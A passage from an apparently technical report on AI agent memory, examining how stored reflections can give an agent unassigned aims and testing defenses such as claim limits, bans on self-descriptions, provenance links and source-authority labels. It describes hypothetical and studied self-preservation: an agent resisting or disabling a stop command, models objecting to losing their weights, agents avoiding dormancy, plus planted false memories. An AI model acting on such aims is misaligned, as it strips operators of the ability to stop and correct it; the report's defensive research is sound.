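General lessons gave the best results with every model, but partly because they also drew on failures. On the shopping tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 49.7 per cent with lessons from successes and failures, and 46.5 per cent with lessons from successes alone. It completed 44.4 per cent with routines and 40.6 per cent with raw records. Abstraction therefore seems to help, but by less than the differences in the table.

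*Memory Transfer Learning* (2026), by Kim, Kang and colleagues, measured more directly what an agent gains from memories of other kinds of work. The researchers used six coding benchmarks, ranging from programming puzzles to repairs in large codebases and machine-learning research. On each benchmark, the agent could read only memories from the other five. They tested four forms of memory with GPT-5-mini and counted a task as solved if the agent succeeded within three attempts.

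| Memory from other benchmarks | Average solved |
|---|---|
| None | 52.3% |
| Raw records of commands and results | 53.4% |
| Reusable routines | 53.8% |
| Summaries of each attempt | 54.6% |
| General insights | 56.0% |

More abstract memories helped more. General insights added 3.7 percentage points with GPT-5-mini, 2.6 with DeepSeek V3.2 and 1.8 with Qwen3-Coder. A developer who confined every reflection to the benchmark that produced it would lose these gains, roughly two to four points. The true loss could be smaller, because the researchers did not add outside memories to an agent that already had its own, and the two sets may contain many of the same lessons.

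Kim and colleagues compared the two sources of memories on three of the benchmarks. With no memory, an agent solved 58.4 per cent of tasks. Using ReasoningBank's method, it solved 60.1 per cent with 97 memories from the same benchmark and 63.0 per cent with 431 memories from other benchmarks. They also found that larger collections work better, so this doesn't show that memories from other benchmarks are better.

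How much benefit a limit removes depends heavily on where the developer sets it. The researchers had GPT-5 sort the reasons for the improvements, and most were general working habits, such as inspecting code before editing it, keeping to the required output format and writing a quick test. Specific algorithms accounted for only 5.5 per cent. All six benchmarks involved code, so a limit to "programming tasks" would have kept the whole measured benefit, while a limit to one repository would have lost it. Memories from less closely related tasks may add less. Another system, AgentKB, had 5,899 memories from general reasoning tasks and solved 61.3 per cent on the same three benchmarks.

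A developer could therefore limit where a reflection applies based on the type of claim it makes. Working habits could apply to all programming, and facts about a tool only to that tool and version. The migration agent would keep the habit of running a quick test wherever it writes code, but its conclusions about interruptions would apply only to migration jobs.

Narrower limits would also prevent some failures. Kim and colleagues examined tasks that the agent solved without memory and failed with it. In one, it took a way of writing files in the language R and applied it to a C++ project. In another, it used a lesson about rigorous checking to justify a shortcut.

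The case for general lessons is still not settled. Both studies compared the researchers' own method with alternatives, and both measured whether agents completed tasks, not whether abstract memories made them less safe. The overgeneralized refund and member-ID rules suggest that such memories might. But a lesson can be worded abstractly and still be used only in a narrow set of situations.

### Applying the limits to the four reflections

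R1 ("migrations fail when interrupted, so save progress every ten minutes") is the most useful of the four, but only the first half, a claim about causes, clearly passes. The second half is a method the agent has not yet tried, so it doesn't qualify as a method that worked. A strict program would store only the cause. The agent would have to think of saving progress in the next session, and the program could then store that method with its result. This delays good advice by one episode. A looser program could admit untested methods under a separate label.

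R2 ("I am an agent that always finishes its work") does not describe an event, a cause or a method, so it would fail even without a separate ban on first-person statements. R3 fails because it is an instruction the agent has given itself. The model could still store much of R3's content in a permitted form, such as "migrations finish when nobody interrupts them". This statement is probably true and is close to the first half of R1. It gives the agent a fact to consider in a later session without telling it what to do.

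R4 is harder to exclude because it has the form of a causal claim. With "essential" changed to "necessary", it fits CLIN's first pattern almost word for word. A developer could require each causal claim to include a checkable prediction that states the conditions, the expected result and a result that would count against the claim. R4 has none of these, and "reliable service" is too vague to test. The model would instead have to write something like "a version 4.2 migration that stops halfway without saved progress will fail". An engineer can test that claim on a copy of the database, and it no longer presents uninterrupted operation as valuable in itself.

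Nobody appears to have tested such a requirement on stored aims, and it has two evident weaknesses. First, it would exclude some of the most useful lessons. Advice to inspect code before editing it yields no precise prediction about a single task, and an agent might need hundreds of episodes to show that it helps. Yet such habits transferred best between the coding benchmarks. A developer could require predictions only for claims about causes, but a model could then classify R4 as a working habit, which would exempt it.

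The second weakness is that a checkable claim can still support an aim. "The service misses its uptime target in any month with three interrupted migrations" is specific and possibly true, but an agent that cares about uptime could take it as a reason to resist a stop command. If the agent avoids interruptions, someone else would have to test the claim deliberately.

Reflections about methods raise a similar problem. Suppose the migration agent once disabled the stop command and the job then finished. "Disabling the stop command allowed the migration to finish" reports a method that worked under known conditions, so it passes the limit on content. Restricting the reflection to migration jobs doesn't help, since those are the jobs an operator may need to stop. The developer would have to set the agent's permissions so that it cannot disable the stop command, whatever its memory contains.

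## Banning statements about the agent itself

A strict list of permitted claims would exclude R2 and R3, but it can also exclude general habits and untested advice. A developer could instead ban only statements about the agent itself. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much self-descriptions affect an agent's behavior and what the agent loses without them.

### Five kinds of self-description

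Self-characterizations can be sorted by what they claim about the agent. All the examples here could come from the database migration agent.

| Type | Example | Could it carry a standing aim? |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | "I am bad at regular expressions" | Rarely, although "only I can run migrations safely" gives the agent a reason to stay in charge |
| Trait | R2: "I am an agent that always finishes its work" | Yes, if the agent treats the trait as a standard to live up to |
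| Value | "I care about uptime above all" | Yes, because the agent can promote the value in any task |
| Role | "I am the guardian of the billing database" | Yes, because a role can bring duties that nobody assigned |
| Goal | R3: "I should make sure I am not interrupted" | It is one already, if it reaches beyond the episode |

Real agents produce similar statements. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, discussions of identity often developed into declarations of sovereignty, according to *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026). Other posts described scheduling jobs to prevent dormancy and improving memory to survive system resets. These posts resemble R3, but they don't show whether an owner had asked for the jobs or the memory improvements.

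A description of an agent may give it an aim even if the description mentions no goal or value. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five models on short dialogues about what the word "I" refers to. Depending on the version, a model learned that it was its weights, its running process, its model family, its objective or its preferences. The researchers filtered the dialogues to remove preferences, intentions and value judgements. They then described a maintainer who wanted to end one of the five things, and asked the model whether it approved.

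On average, each version objected to losing the thing it identified with more often than the untrained models did. The rejection rate rose by 52 percentage points for a running process, 45 for weights, 27 for a model family, 24 for preferences and 8 for an objective. Fourteen of the 20 rejection rates for the other losses fell, so resistance did not increase in general.

The nearest equivalent in a memory store would be a role statement such as "I am the process that runs the migrations". It contains no goal, but it might make the agent less willing to let an operator end that process. The comparison is loose because training on 1,200 dialogues changed each version's weights, whereas a reflection is a sentence in a prompt. The models also chose between fixed options in hypothetical cases, and Hao and Ho did not test whether the models would act on their choices.

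### Enforcing the ban

The easiest method is to add an instruction to the reflection prompt. The prompt in *Memory as Belief* (2026) already calls only for reasoning rules, calculation procedures, checks and pitfalls that would help with similar problems. A developer could add a line forbidding statements about the agent, but the model might not follow it, especially if other text in the prompt encourages such statements. The persona file in *Is this machine playing?* (2026) contains a similar conflict. It describes the agent as "becoming someone" and instructs it to update the files that serve as its memory, but the last line forbids it to modify the persona file itself.

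A record form can omit any field about the agent and require each record's subject to be a tool, file, service or customer from an existing list. But the claim about that subject is still free text, so the model could select a migration tool as the subject and write that the tool works best "when I am not interrupted".

A classifier checks each reflection before the program stores it. The simplest kind searches for phrases. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) used this method to find passages in which a model called itself an artificial system. A narrow pattern that required "AI" or "language model" missed sentences like "No, I'm just a computer", which a broader first-person pattern caught. A hand check of 452 flagged passages found 19 false alarms (4.2 per cent), mostly because "model" had another meaning. Checking flagged passages does not show how many the patterns missed.

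Reflections are harder to filter this way because some, like R3, don't say what kind of thing the speaker is. A filter that flagged every "I" would also block "I ran the migration at 02:00", an ordinary record of an event. A language model could apply a written rubric instead. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) has one for Moltbook posts. It requires that the writer identify with AI agents as a group and do at least two of three things: claim that agents share a circumstance, distinguish them from others, or say what they are owed, threatened by or obliged to do. R2 and R3 would both fall short, so a memory filter would need a lower threshold. The question about what agents are owed or obliged to do is still useful, because it picks out the statements most like aims.

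The program can also rewrite a self-description in task terms. Suppose the migration agent concludes, "I am bad at regular expressions", which are patterns for searching text. The program could look up the relevant episodes, count the results and store this instead:

> Between 1 and 30 September 2026, the first draft of a regular expression failed its tests in 7 of 12 tasks. Run the tests before using a new expression.

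The original sentence is a permanent judgment that might lead the agent to avoid work it could do. An engineer can check the new version against the records and replace it when the agent improves or the developer installs another model. The instruction also gives the agent something to do about the problem.

A count is usually better evidence than the model's opinion of itself. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), agents running on GPT-5.2-Codex reviewed finished work on 100 software tasks and estimated an average success rate of 73 per cent, when the true rate was 35 per cent. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that seeing past failures made some models less overconfident and better at choosing which tasks to attempt, while others did not improve. The instruction to run the tests can help even if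 the model remains overconfident, so it is worth keeping alongside the count.

Rewriting can turn an aim that a filter can catch into one that passes. If the program asks a model to remove mentions of the agent from R3, the model could produce R4 ("uninterrupted operation is essential to reliable service"). To avoid this, the rewriter should work from the episode records instead of the original sentence. The records behind R3 show only that three migrations failed after interruptions, which is close to the first half of R1.

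A working ban would stop R2 and R3, since both are about the agent, and let R1 through. R4 would also pass, even with better detection of self-reference, because it contains none. R3 might pass a simple filter if the model dropped the pronoun and wrote "avoid interruptions during migrations". The ban therefore works best as an addition to limits on what a reflection may claim.

### Changing a self-description and changing it back

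If a bad self-description gets into storage, a developer can delete it or restore an earlier version. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, tested whether restoring the earlier version also restores the agent's conduct. The agent ran on GPT-4.1 mini. Its original description called for care, thoroughness and openness about uncertainty, while an edited one called for short, decisive answers with few caveats. Tallam compared four conditions:

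- **Control:** the original description and no stored memories
- **Edited:** the edited description and no stored memories
- **Edited with memory:** the edited description, plus memories from conversations in which a user kept asking for speed and confidence
- **Restored:** the original description, with those memories still in place

The agent gave advice on five tasks with missing or ambiguous information: a security patch, a suspicious payment, a possible data breach, a vendor contract and an urgent fix to a live system. A larger model, GPT-4.1, scored the answers from 1 to 7. The trait score measures how closely an answer fits the decisive style of the edited description.

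| Condition | Trait | Action bias | Thoroughness | Awareness of uncertainty | Fit with current description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 2.0 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited | 7.0 | 6.0 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited with memory | 7.0 | 6.4 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 7.0 |
| Restored | 5.4 | 5.2 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.6 |

The edit alone raised the trait score from 2.0 to the maximum of 7.0. Restoring the original description lowered it only to 5.4. Tallam divided the change that remained by the full change:

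(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 3.4 / 5.0 = 0.68

About two-thirds of the shift therefore survived. The same calculation gives 0.65 for action bias and 0.94 for both thoroughness and awareness of uncertainty. These results suggest that a self-description can steer an agent strongly, and that much of the change remains in other memories after the old description is restored. If so, stopping R2 before it is stored is much better than deleting it months later.

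Tallam's experiment lacks an important control, an agent that stored the same conversations under the original description. The user in those conversations wanted quick, confident answers and explicitly asked the agent to remember that speed mattered more than completeness, so the restored agent may simply have been following those wishes. The edited description also included direct instructions, such as to minimize caveats, so the jump to 7.0 partly reflects the model following instructions.

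The test also used only one small model and five tasks. The judge was another model from the same company, and it had access to the agent's current description when it scored each answer.

Tallam also ran a pilot on ten tasks with GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. It used no judge and measured how far each answer was from the control answer. The memories were 50 neutral technical questions and answers. When Tallam restored the original description but kept the memories, the answers were still, on average, nearly 80 per cent as far from the control in meaning as they had been with the edited description and memories. This may be a lasting effect of the edited description, but adding 50 items to a prompt could change the answers whatever the earlier description was. The pilot cannot separate the two explanations because it had no condition that both restored the description and cleared the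 memories. Tallam plans a larger study that includes this condition.

Another experiment compared how strongly an agent's memories and its assigned persona influence it. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (Alisch, Murthy and colleagues, 2026) simulated a social network of fifty agents running on Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, each of which had a fixed persona and wrote its own memories. In one run, the researchers added an agent with a strongly authoritarian persona. They then made copies of twenty ordinary agents, replaced either the memories or the persona with the authoritarian agent's, and gave the copies a set of personality tests. Either change moved the results about 60 per cent of the way towards the authoritarian agent's, though the memories had a slightly larger effect.

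The researchers also swapped the memories and conversation histories of two agents, an authoritarian one that had stopped acting and an ordinary one, and then restarted the simulation. The ordinary agent took no actions after receiving the authoritarian agent's history, compared with 49 in an unaltered run. The authoritarian agent took only four with the ordinary agent's history.

These findings are a reason not to rely on the ban alone, because an agent's memories can affect its conduct about as much as its formal self-description. But the agents chose what to write in their memories, and those memories may have included many statements about themselves. Alisch and colleagues did not test memories without such statements, which a ban would produce. All twenty pairs also used the same authoritarian agent, simulation and model.

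### Self-descriptions written by people

An agent that is banned from writing about itself can still have a self-description. A person can write one that the agent reads but cannot change, and there is some evidence that this keeps an agent steady.

*The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) examines a personal agent called Paul that ran on Claude Opus 4.5. One day the agent answered a greeting by referring to Paul as someone else and claiming that it could not message its user. The program running the agent had included Paul's persona in the system prompt, the highest-priority instructions, when the session started, but left it out whenever the session resumed. The agent could still see the conversation history.

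Fraile Navarro calls the result latent identity reversion, because an agent can seem normal while no longer identifying with its persona. In reconstructions of the incident, none of 46 tests failed when the program sent the persona at every turn. When it sent the persona only at the start and then ran automatic check-ins, 37 of 40 sessions failed in at least one way, for example by treating Paul as a third party. Restoring the persona fixed all ten sessions in a follow-up test. Even without it, none of 20 sessions confused the identities after a person and the agent had a conversation containing many details about Paul.

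This is good evidence that a fixed description can preserve an agent's assigned identity, at least in the one model tested. Fraile Navarro measured whether the agent knew its name and recognised its user, so the result does not show that the description prevents new aims. Without the persona, the agent usually called itself Claude, an AI assistant. That would trouble someone attached to Paul but matter little if the agent's job were running database migrations. A task agent may need only a short statement of its job and limits.

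A developer can enforce such an arrangement with file permissions. OpenClaw, an open-source program for running personal agents, keeps an agent's core truths, personality traits and safety boundaries in a file named SOUL.md (*Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, 2026). In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), researchers gave OpenClaw agents read-only persona files to try to prevent personality drift. Read-only permissions protect the file more reliably than an instruction does, though an agent could still write R2 in its general memory.

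*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that allows more change. Several agents can share a persona, and each works from its own copy, which it may edit. Only a person can publish those edits to the shared version. If one agent added R2 to its copy, the others would not receive the sentence through the shared persona unless a person published it, but the first agent would still read it in its own system prompt in later sessions.

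Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Synergy* that an agent that works with people for months needs to develop a stable identity of its own so that others can recognise and trust it. Their system sorts long-term memories into eight categories: self, user, relationship, preference, asset, insight, knowledge and general. It stores experience separately, recording what the user wanted, which steps the agent took and how useful each record later proved.

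This separation could help a developer who disagrees with Nie and colleagues about identity, because the program could block or review the "self" category without affecting the lessons from past work. Those lessons can be valuable. Synergy's score on SWE-bench Verified with Qwen 3.5 rose from 63.0 to 82.6 per cent as it accumulated experience over 15 passes through the same 500 tasks. Repeating the same tasks probably inflated the gain, and the researchers did not test the system with the self category turned off. Blocking or reviewing that category would also depend on the system filing reflections correctly. It would probably put R2 under "self", but it could file R3 as a preference and R4 as an insight.

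### What different agents would lose

Under this ban, a task agent mainly loses self-knowledge, though the program can preserve much of it as counts and instructions. Training can also preserve it. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes rewarding an agent when its stated confidence matched the result. The agent got better at recognising early which tasks it would fail, without succeeding at fewer of them, and it needed no stored statement about its abilities. The evidence comes mainly from a small model in two text-based environments, and the training improved the agent's ability to spot tasks it found hard more than its ability to spot individual attempts that were going wrong.

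A ban would also remove restraints that an agent places on itself, like those that characters added to their profiles in the desert simulation. The migration agent might resolve, "I never delete a backup without asking." Most operators would welcome this, but a filter would treat it like R3 because it is a standing commitment nobody assigned. The program could send such statements to a person, who could add the good ones to the agent's instructions. Those restraints would then have an operator's authority, though reviewing the statements would take some of that person's time.

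Companions would lose more under the ban, because a user may want a companion to remember the manner it has developed with them or its promise to ask how an interview went. A developer can preserve some of this by recording facts about the user, such as that she enjoys being teased about her cooking. The promise is a statement about what the agent will do, but the ban should allow it because it serves something the user wants. Without such exceptions, the companion might seem like a different character from one week to the next.

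A complete ban would defeat much of the purpose of simulating characters. The characters in Generative Agents could keep the short description of their name, age, traits and lifestyle that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) mentions, but one of them, Klaus, could no longer come to see himself as dedicated to research. A designer can control this kind of development instead of forbidding it. In *Self-Emergence Agent Architecture* (2026), the program gives each character numerical scores for traits such as cooperativeness and tells the model not to invent traits that contradict them.

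*Emergi-PersonaOS* (2026) lets a character's persona change over time, but keeps its lasting beliefs fixed during each situation and links later revisions to recorded events. Its developers ran it on material from all 141 episodes of the television series *Young Sheldon*. The system kept those links over a long story, but the developers did not test whether the links prevent unwanted aims. An unwanted aim does little harm while a character can act only inside its simulation, but if a developer gives it access to a real email account, its self-descriptions need the same controls as any other agent's.

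## Linking each reflection to the episodes behind it

A limit on permitted claims and a ban on self-descriptions both filter reflections by their wording. The ban allows R4 ("uninterrupted operation is essential to reliable service"), and with small changes the limit might allow it too. A developer can also examine where a reflection came from. This requires a provenance link, a stored pointer from the reflection to the episodes or other evidence the agent drew it from.

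A program can use these links for four checks, each more demanding than the last:

- Existence: the reflection cites at least one record, and that record is in the store.
- Support: the cited record backs up the claim.
- Independence: enough separate episodes back up the claim.
- Authority: the source of the claim entitles the agent to use it in the way it intends.

Generative Agents stores pointers to the records that the model cites for a reflection, but Park and colleagues describe no step that tests whether those records support the conclusion. The model could cite three irrelevant records and the program would still store what it wrote. The pointers would still help an engineer who investigated later, who could follow them from R2 ("I am an agent that always finishes its work") and discover three jobs that the agent did not finish.

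### Checking the evidence at the time of use

In January 2026, GitHub, a company that hosts code for software developers, described a memory for its Copilot coding agents that does check for support. When an agent discovers something likely to matter in future tasks, it stores a record with four fields. GitHub's example comes from an agent that reviewed a code change and noticed the same version number in three files:

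| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Subject | Keeping the version number synchronized |
| Fact | The number must match in the client software, the server and the documentation |
| Citations | One line in each of the three files |
| Reason | A mismatch can break the connection or cause subtle bugs |

When a session starts, the program loads the most recent memories for the code repository. The prompt instructs the agent to open the cited lines before relying on a memory. If the code contradicts the memory, or the lines no longer exist, the prompt encourages the agent to store a corrected version. If the cited lines still support the memory and it is useful, the agent can store it again, which refreshes its timestamp.

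GitHub had considered a separate service to tidy the store continually, but expected it to be complex and expensive. Agents would still have had to reconcile memories with the current code when they used them. Opening a few files was simpler and caused no significant delay in the company's tests.

The company also planted false memories that contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or nonexistent lines. It reports that agents checked the citations, found the contradictions and corrected the memories in all its test cases, but it does not give the number of cases. The result is encouraging, although these errors were fairly easy to catch because the code contradicted them.

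It would be harder to catch a conclusion that goes beyond what a genuine citation supports. In the version-number example, the three lines show that the numbers match today, but not that they must match or that a mismatch would break anything. The agent inferred the last two claims, and rereading the files cannot confirm them.

GitHub then compared agents with and without memory in developers' ordinary work. Developers merged 90 per cent of the coding agent's proposed changes when it had memory, against 83 per cent when it did not. For the code-review agent, positive feedback was 77 per cent with memory and 75 per cent without. These are the company's own figures. GitHub did not test memory without citations, so the comparison does not show how much of the seven-point gain came from checking them. Still, the results suggest that a memory built around citations can be useful in practice.

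Copilot's citations point to code, which an agent can reopen to see whether a fact still holds. An agent cannot recheck a past session this way, but the session's log is evidence of whether the agent drew a fair conclusion from it. The database migration agent would need both kinds of link. "The tool cannot resume an interrupted job" should cite the tool's code or manual, while "three migrations failed after interruptions" should cite the three sessions. If the developer accepted only citations to code, the agent would struggle to support R3 ("I should make sure I am not interrupted"), but it would also struggle to support many useful lessons about working methods.

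### Storing the result of a check

Copilot's agents repeat the check whenever they use a memory. A program can instead judge the evidence once and keep the verdict with the memory, as Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *MemGuard*, propose. After each task, a language model acting as a verifier reads the log and gives scores from 1 to 5 on four questions: whether the agent completed the task, whether the log supports its final output, whether its actions were valid, and whether the lesson would transfer to other tasks. The program converts each score to a number between 0 and 1 and averages them:

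reward = average of (score − 1) / 4

A model then extracts up to three memories from the log. It is instructed to cite a specific passage for each memory and to reject any memory without one. A memory becomes active only if the reward is at least 0.70 and a separate confidence measure is at least 0.60.

In one example, a web agent filtered a table, edited the first row and saved the change. A confirmation appeared, but the agent had never checked that it was editing the right row. The verifier gave scores of 3, 3, 3 and 2. Assuming full confidence in each score, the reward was (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.25) / 4, or about 0.44. The program therefore stored a provisional warning to check the row's identity, rather than storing "edit the first row" as a working method.

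The program stores the reward, confidence, verdict and date with each memory, and later uses them to rank memories for retrieval, settle conflicts and archive weak entries. Wang and colleagues compared this system with ReasoningBank, the method described earlier that stores general lessons, and with a filter that used the verifier only when admitting memories. The table gives the results for Qwen-3.5-Plus. The Mind2Web column shows the number of successful steps, and the other columns show the number of successful tasks.

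| Method | Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command line) | SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | WebArena (websites) | Mind2Web (websites) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 60.8% | 76.6% | 44.2% | 42.3% |
| ReasoningBank | 64.6% | 80.1% | 50.5% | 46.2% |
| Verifier at admission only | 64.8% | 81.9% | 52.0% | 50.0% |
| MemGuard | 67.4% | 83.6% | 58.4% | 51.8% |

MemGuard had the highest success rate in all 16 combinations of four models and four benchmarks. The stored verdicts probably explain part of its lead over the admission filter, but MemGuard also merges duplicates and keeps warnings separate from advice. The researchers did not test a version that dropped only the requirement to cite a passage.

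The researchers inspected 800 of the verifier's decisions and disagreed with 124, including 60 in which it had wrongly accepted something. Later checks kept 38 of those 60 from becoming active memories. Twelve of the remaining 22 influenced an agent's action, and six were associated with a failed task.

None of the four questions covers whether a memory gives the agent a goal. An uninterrupted migration would probably score well on completion and validity, and the question about transfer favours lessons that apply widely. R3 or R4 could therefore receive a high reward, which would help it outrank other memories at retrieval. A developer who wanted to use this design against unwanted aims would have to add a question about them.

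### Tracing citations back to separate episodes

Several citations can lead to the same session, especially when reflections cite other reflections. A program can find out by following the pointers down to the original records:

1. Put every record that the reflection cites on a list.
2. Take a record off the list. If the program has already examined it, skip it.
3. If the record is an original observation or action, note which episode it came from.
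4. If the record is another reflection, add everything it cites to the list. If it cites nothing, or a cited record is missing, report a broken link.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the list is empty, then count the different episodes.

Skipping examined records also stops the program from running forever if two edited reflections cite each other.

Suppose the migration agent concludes that version 4.2 of the migration tool fails when the database is busy, and cites three records:

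| Cited record | What it rests on | Original episode |
|---|---|---|
| Log entry: the migration timed out at 14:05 | Nothing further, because it is an original record | Session 41 |
| Note written after the session: heavy traffic caused the timeout | Two log entries | Session 41 |
| Weekly summary: migrations time out under load | The note written after the session | Session 41 |

The three citations count as one episode. Without the trace, the agent might treat one bad afternoon as a pattern.

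The count is an upper limit on the support for a claim, because some of the original episodes may have little to do with the final conclusion. The program should therefore compare the conclusion directly with those episodes. If it checks each reflection only against the one below it, it can miss a gradual exaggeration. For example, "Interruptions made three migrations fail" could become "uninterrupted operation matters to the service" and then R4. Each step adds only a little, but three failed migrations do not show that anything is essential.

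### When separate episodes share a cause

Different sessions can still repeat the same error. Three migrations might fail during one network outage, or three agents might copy the same outdated note. Qi, Xu and Li study this problem in *When Not to Write Memory* (2026), using a program called GovMem. It groups similar observations but does not count them as independent if they share a prompt, a tool, earlier context or an originating event. It then looks for evidence against the claim they support, checks where the claim applies, and decides whether to store it, reject it or send it to a person.

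The researchers tested GovMem on 120 possible memories from their own project, each labelled by people as safe or unsafe to store. The main alternative counted different sources and checked where a claim applied, but not whether the sources depended on one another.

| Method | Share of stored memories that were unsafe | Share of safe memories stored automatically | Share of all candidates sent to review |
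|---|---|---|---|
| Count different sources and check scope | 37.1% | 98.5% | 4.2% |
| GovMem | 3.2% | 44.8% | 69.2% |
| Send all dependent evidence to review | 3.3% | 88.1% | 49.2% |
| GPT-5.5 as judge | 9.7% | 97.0% | 37.5% |

GovMem stored 31 memories automatically, and only one was unsafe. But it stored fewer than half of the safe candidates and left most candidates for a person to review. A much simpler rule, which sent anything based on dependent evidence to review, was almost as safe and stored about twice as many safe memories. Most of the benefit seems to come from knowing which observations depend on each other, so a developer may not need GovMem's more elaborate procedure. All these results come from one small project. On the 35 candidates held back for a final test, the share of GovMem's automatically stored memories that were unsafe rose to 11.1 per cent.

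The researchers also took candidates from the logs of two other coding agents, SWE-agent and OpenHands. Human reviewers examined 133 of them and judged none safe to store automatically, rejecting 114 and marking 19 for further review. Eleven of the rejected candidates had passed an automated verification check. Although the evidence they cited existed and did not verify their claims, it looked like verification, usually because it contained standard test messages, file listings or the agent's own commentary.

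Qi and colleagues selected these candidates because they looked promising or suspicious, so the result does not mean automatic storage always fails. The two reviewers also gave the same initial label in only 78 cases. Most of their disagreements were about whether to reject a candidate or keep reviewing it, and there was no candidate that both initially considered safe.

A stored reflection can also create its own apparent support. Once the program has loaded R4 into later sessions, the agent may repeat it in their logs, and a new reflection could cite those logs as fresh evidence. The program could prevent this by recording which reflections it loads into each session and refusing to count that session as independent support for them. Qi and colleagues include a related category, an agent echoing itself, but their analysis found only seven examples of it.

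### Who had the authority to say it

Even a well-supported claim may not justify what an agent does with it. Source authority is what the agent is entitled to do with a stored claim, given where the claim came from. For example, a calendar program can show that Tuesday afternoon is free, but not that the user wants a meeting then.

*When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduces AuthMem-Bench, a test of this problem with 350 pairs of customer-service histories. Both histories in a pair contain the same claim and lead to the same later task, but the user makes the claim in only one of them. In the first history of one pair, the user says that her home city is Asterhaven. In the second, a tool returns a third-party report containing the same claim, and the user never confirms it. An agent that later needs her home city for a profile should use Asterhaven only in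 the first case.

Seven models wrote memories from these histories under seven sets of instructions, five of which the researchers adapted from existing memory products. In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least one claim gained authority that its source did not have. The other combination stored none of the unauthorized claims. On average, the models left out 74.0 per cent of these claims, stored 8.2 per cent with the source intact and stored 17.8 per cent as though they were established. When they kept such a claim, they lost its source about two times in three.

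Omitted claims were hiding much of the problem, so the researchers ran another version with simple instructions, marking the claim and requiring the model to store it. The share of claims that gained unwarranted authority rose from 21.6 to 55.8 per cent. When the instructions also told the model to preserve who had said what and whether the user had agreed, that share fell to 9.9 per cent. The models stored nearly as many claims as before, so leaving out difficult claims does not explain the drop. The share still ranged from 0.6 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 29.7 per cent for GPT-5.4 mini.

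In one group of histories, the assistant suggests a lasting choice and the user neither accepts nor repeats it. Across the 49 combinations, the models stored 13.0 per cent of these suggestions as if the user had decided them, which was nearly half of the suggestions they stored. Suppose the migration agent tells an operator, "I suggest that nobody interrupts migrations", and the operator changes the subject. If the stored memory reads "the operator decided that nobody may interrupt migrations", R3 looks like an assigned goal. It no longer mentions the agent, so it would pass a ban on self-descriptions, and a person reviewing the store might accept it as an instruction. A link to the original message would show that the suggestion came from the agent.

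Outside documents caused this problem more often. When a history contained a procedure from an external source, the models stored it as a standing rule in 34.2 per cent of cases. The migration agent could also acquire R3 this way, from a vendor's manual that advises against interruptions.

### Labels that limit how the agent uses a claim

Zhan and colleagues next gave agents the stored claims directly and tested whether the agents acted on them. The table shows averages across the seven models.

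| What the agent read | Unauthorized actions taken | Authorized tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claim without its source | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| Claim without its source, plus a warning that memory may be unreliable | 26.2% | 26.1% |
| Claim with its source in the sentence | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| Claim without its source, plus a correct authority label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| Claim with its source, plus a correct authority label | 2.7% | 53.9% |

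When claims appeared without their source, agents acted on unauthorized ones as often as on authorized ones. A general warning made agents less likely to act on either kind, by about the same amount, so it did not help them tell the two apart. Mentioning the source in the sentence helped a little. An explicit label helped far more, probably because the prompt also explained what each label allowed.

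The researchers then tested automatically assigned labels. One model identified the message that established each memory, and ordinary code converted that message's speaker into a label. A claim from the user could authorize an action. A claim from the assistant could inform the agent but not establish what the user wanted, and a claim from a tool could not settle an important detail without confirmation. With these labels, unauthorized actions fell from 59 of 350 cases (16.9 per cent) to none. Task success went from 39.7 to 40.0 per cent, a difference of one task.

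This is the best evidence for provenance links, because the protection did not measurably reduce the agent's performance. But the full test used only one pair of models, and each message in the customer-service histories had a clear speaker. Task success was low with or without labels, partly because the memory writer had omitted facts the agent needed.

Labels also work only if the agent follows them. In the earlier test with correct labels but no source in the sentence, GPT-5.4 mini still took 33.1 per cent of the unauthorized actions, while every other model took under 2 per cent. A developer could have ordinary code block such actions whether or not the model follows the label.

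### Why real episodes cannot justify R3

R3 links to three real episodes, so it would pass the existence check. On the support check, the episodes support R3's premise that migrations failed after interruptions, but not its "I should", because a log of what happened cannot establish what the agent ought to pursue. A verifier might miss this gap because the advice sounds sensible and the cited evidence is accurate.

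Even a hundred independent migrations that failed after interruptions would strengthen only the premise. The authority check should stop R3 because no user or operator asked for it. Under the policy in AuthMem-Bench, the agent's own conclusion can inform later decisions but cannot authorize them.

Enforcing that distinction is harder for an aim than for a fact such as a home city. AuthMem-Bench measured whether the agent put a specific value into a given tool call, which a program can check exactly. An aim can influence many small choices, such as when to schedule a job or how quickly to respond to a request to stop, and there may be no single detail for a program to block. The premise also passes all four checks as information, so a later session could read it and reach R3 again.

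A genuine instruction can also become an aim. An operator might say, "Don't let anything interrupt tonight's migration." If the agent turned this into R3, the reflection would link to a real message from someone entitled to give that instruction, but the operator had authorized the goal for only one night. The program would have to check who gave the instruction and compare when and where it applied with when and where the reflection would apply. Models may do this poorly. In AuthMem-Bench, some histories combined a relevant statement from the user with an important detail from a tool. When models stored the resulting claim, they failed to keep the two sources distinct in 393 of 473 cases.

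### The price of keeping and checking links

A link to an episode's log takes up little space, but the log itself can be large and may contain customers' data. If the developer deletes old logs, the links break. Keeping a short extract from each episode is a reasonable compromise, though it may leave out context that would have changed the conclusion. The memories themselves need not take much room. With Qwen-3.5-Plus, MemGuard's finished memory bank occupied 3.0 megabytes, compared with 2.1 for ReasoningBank.

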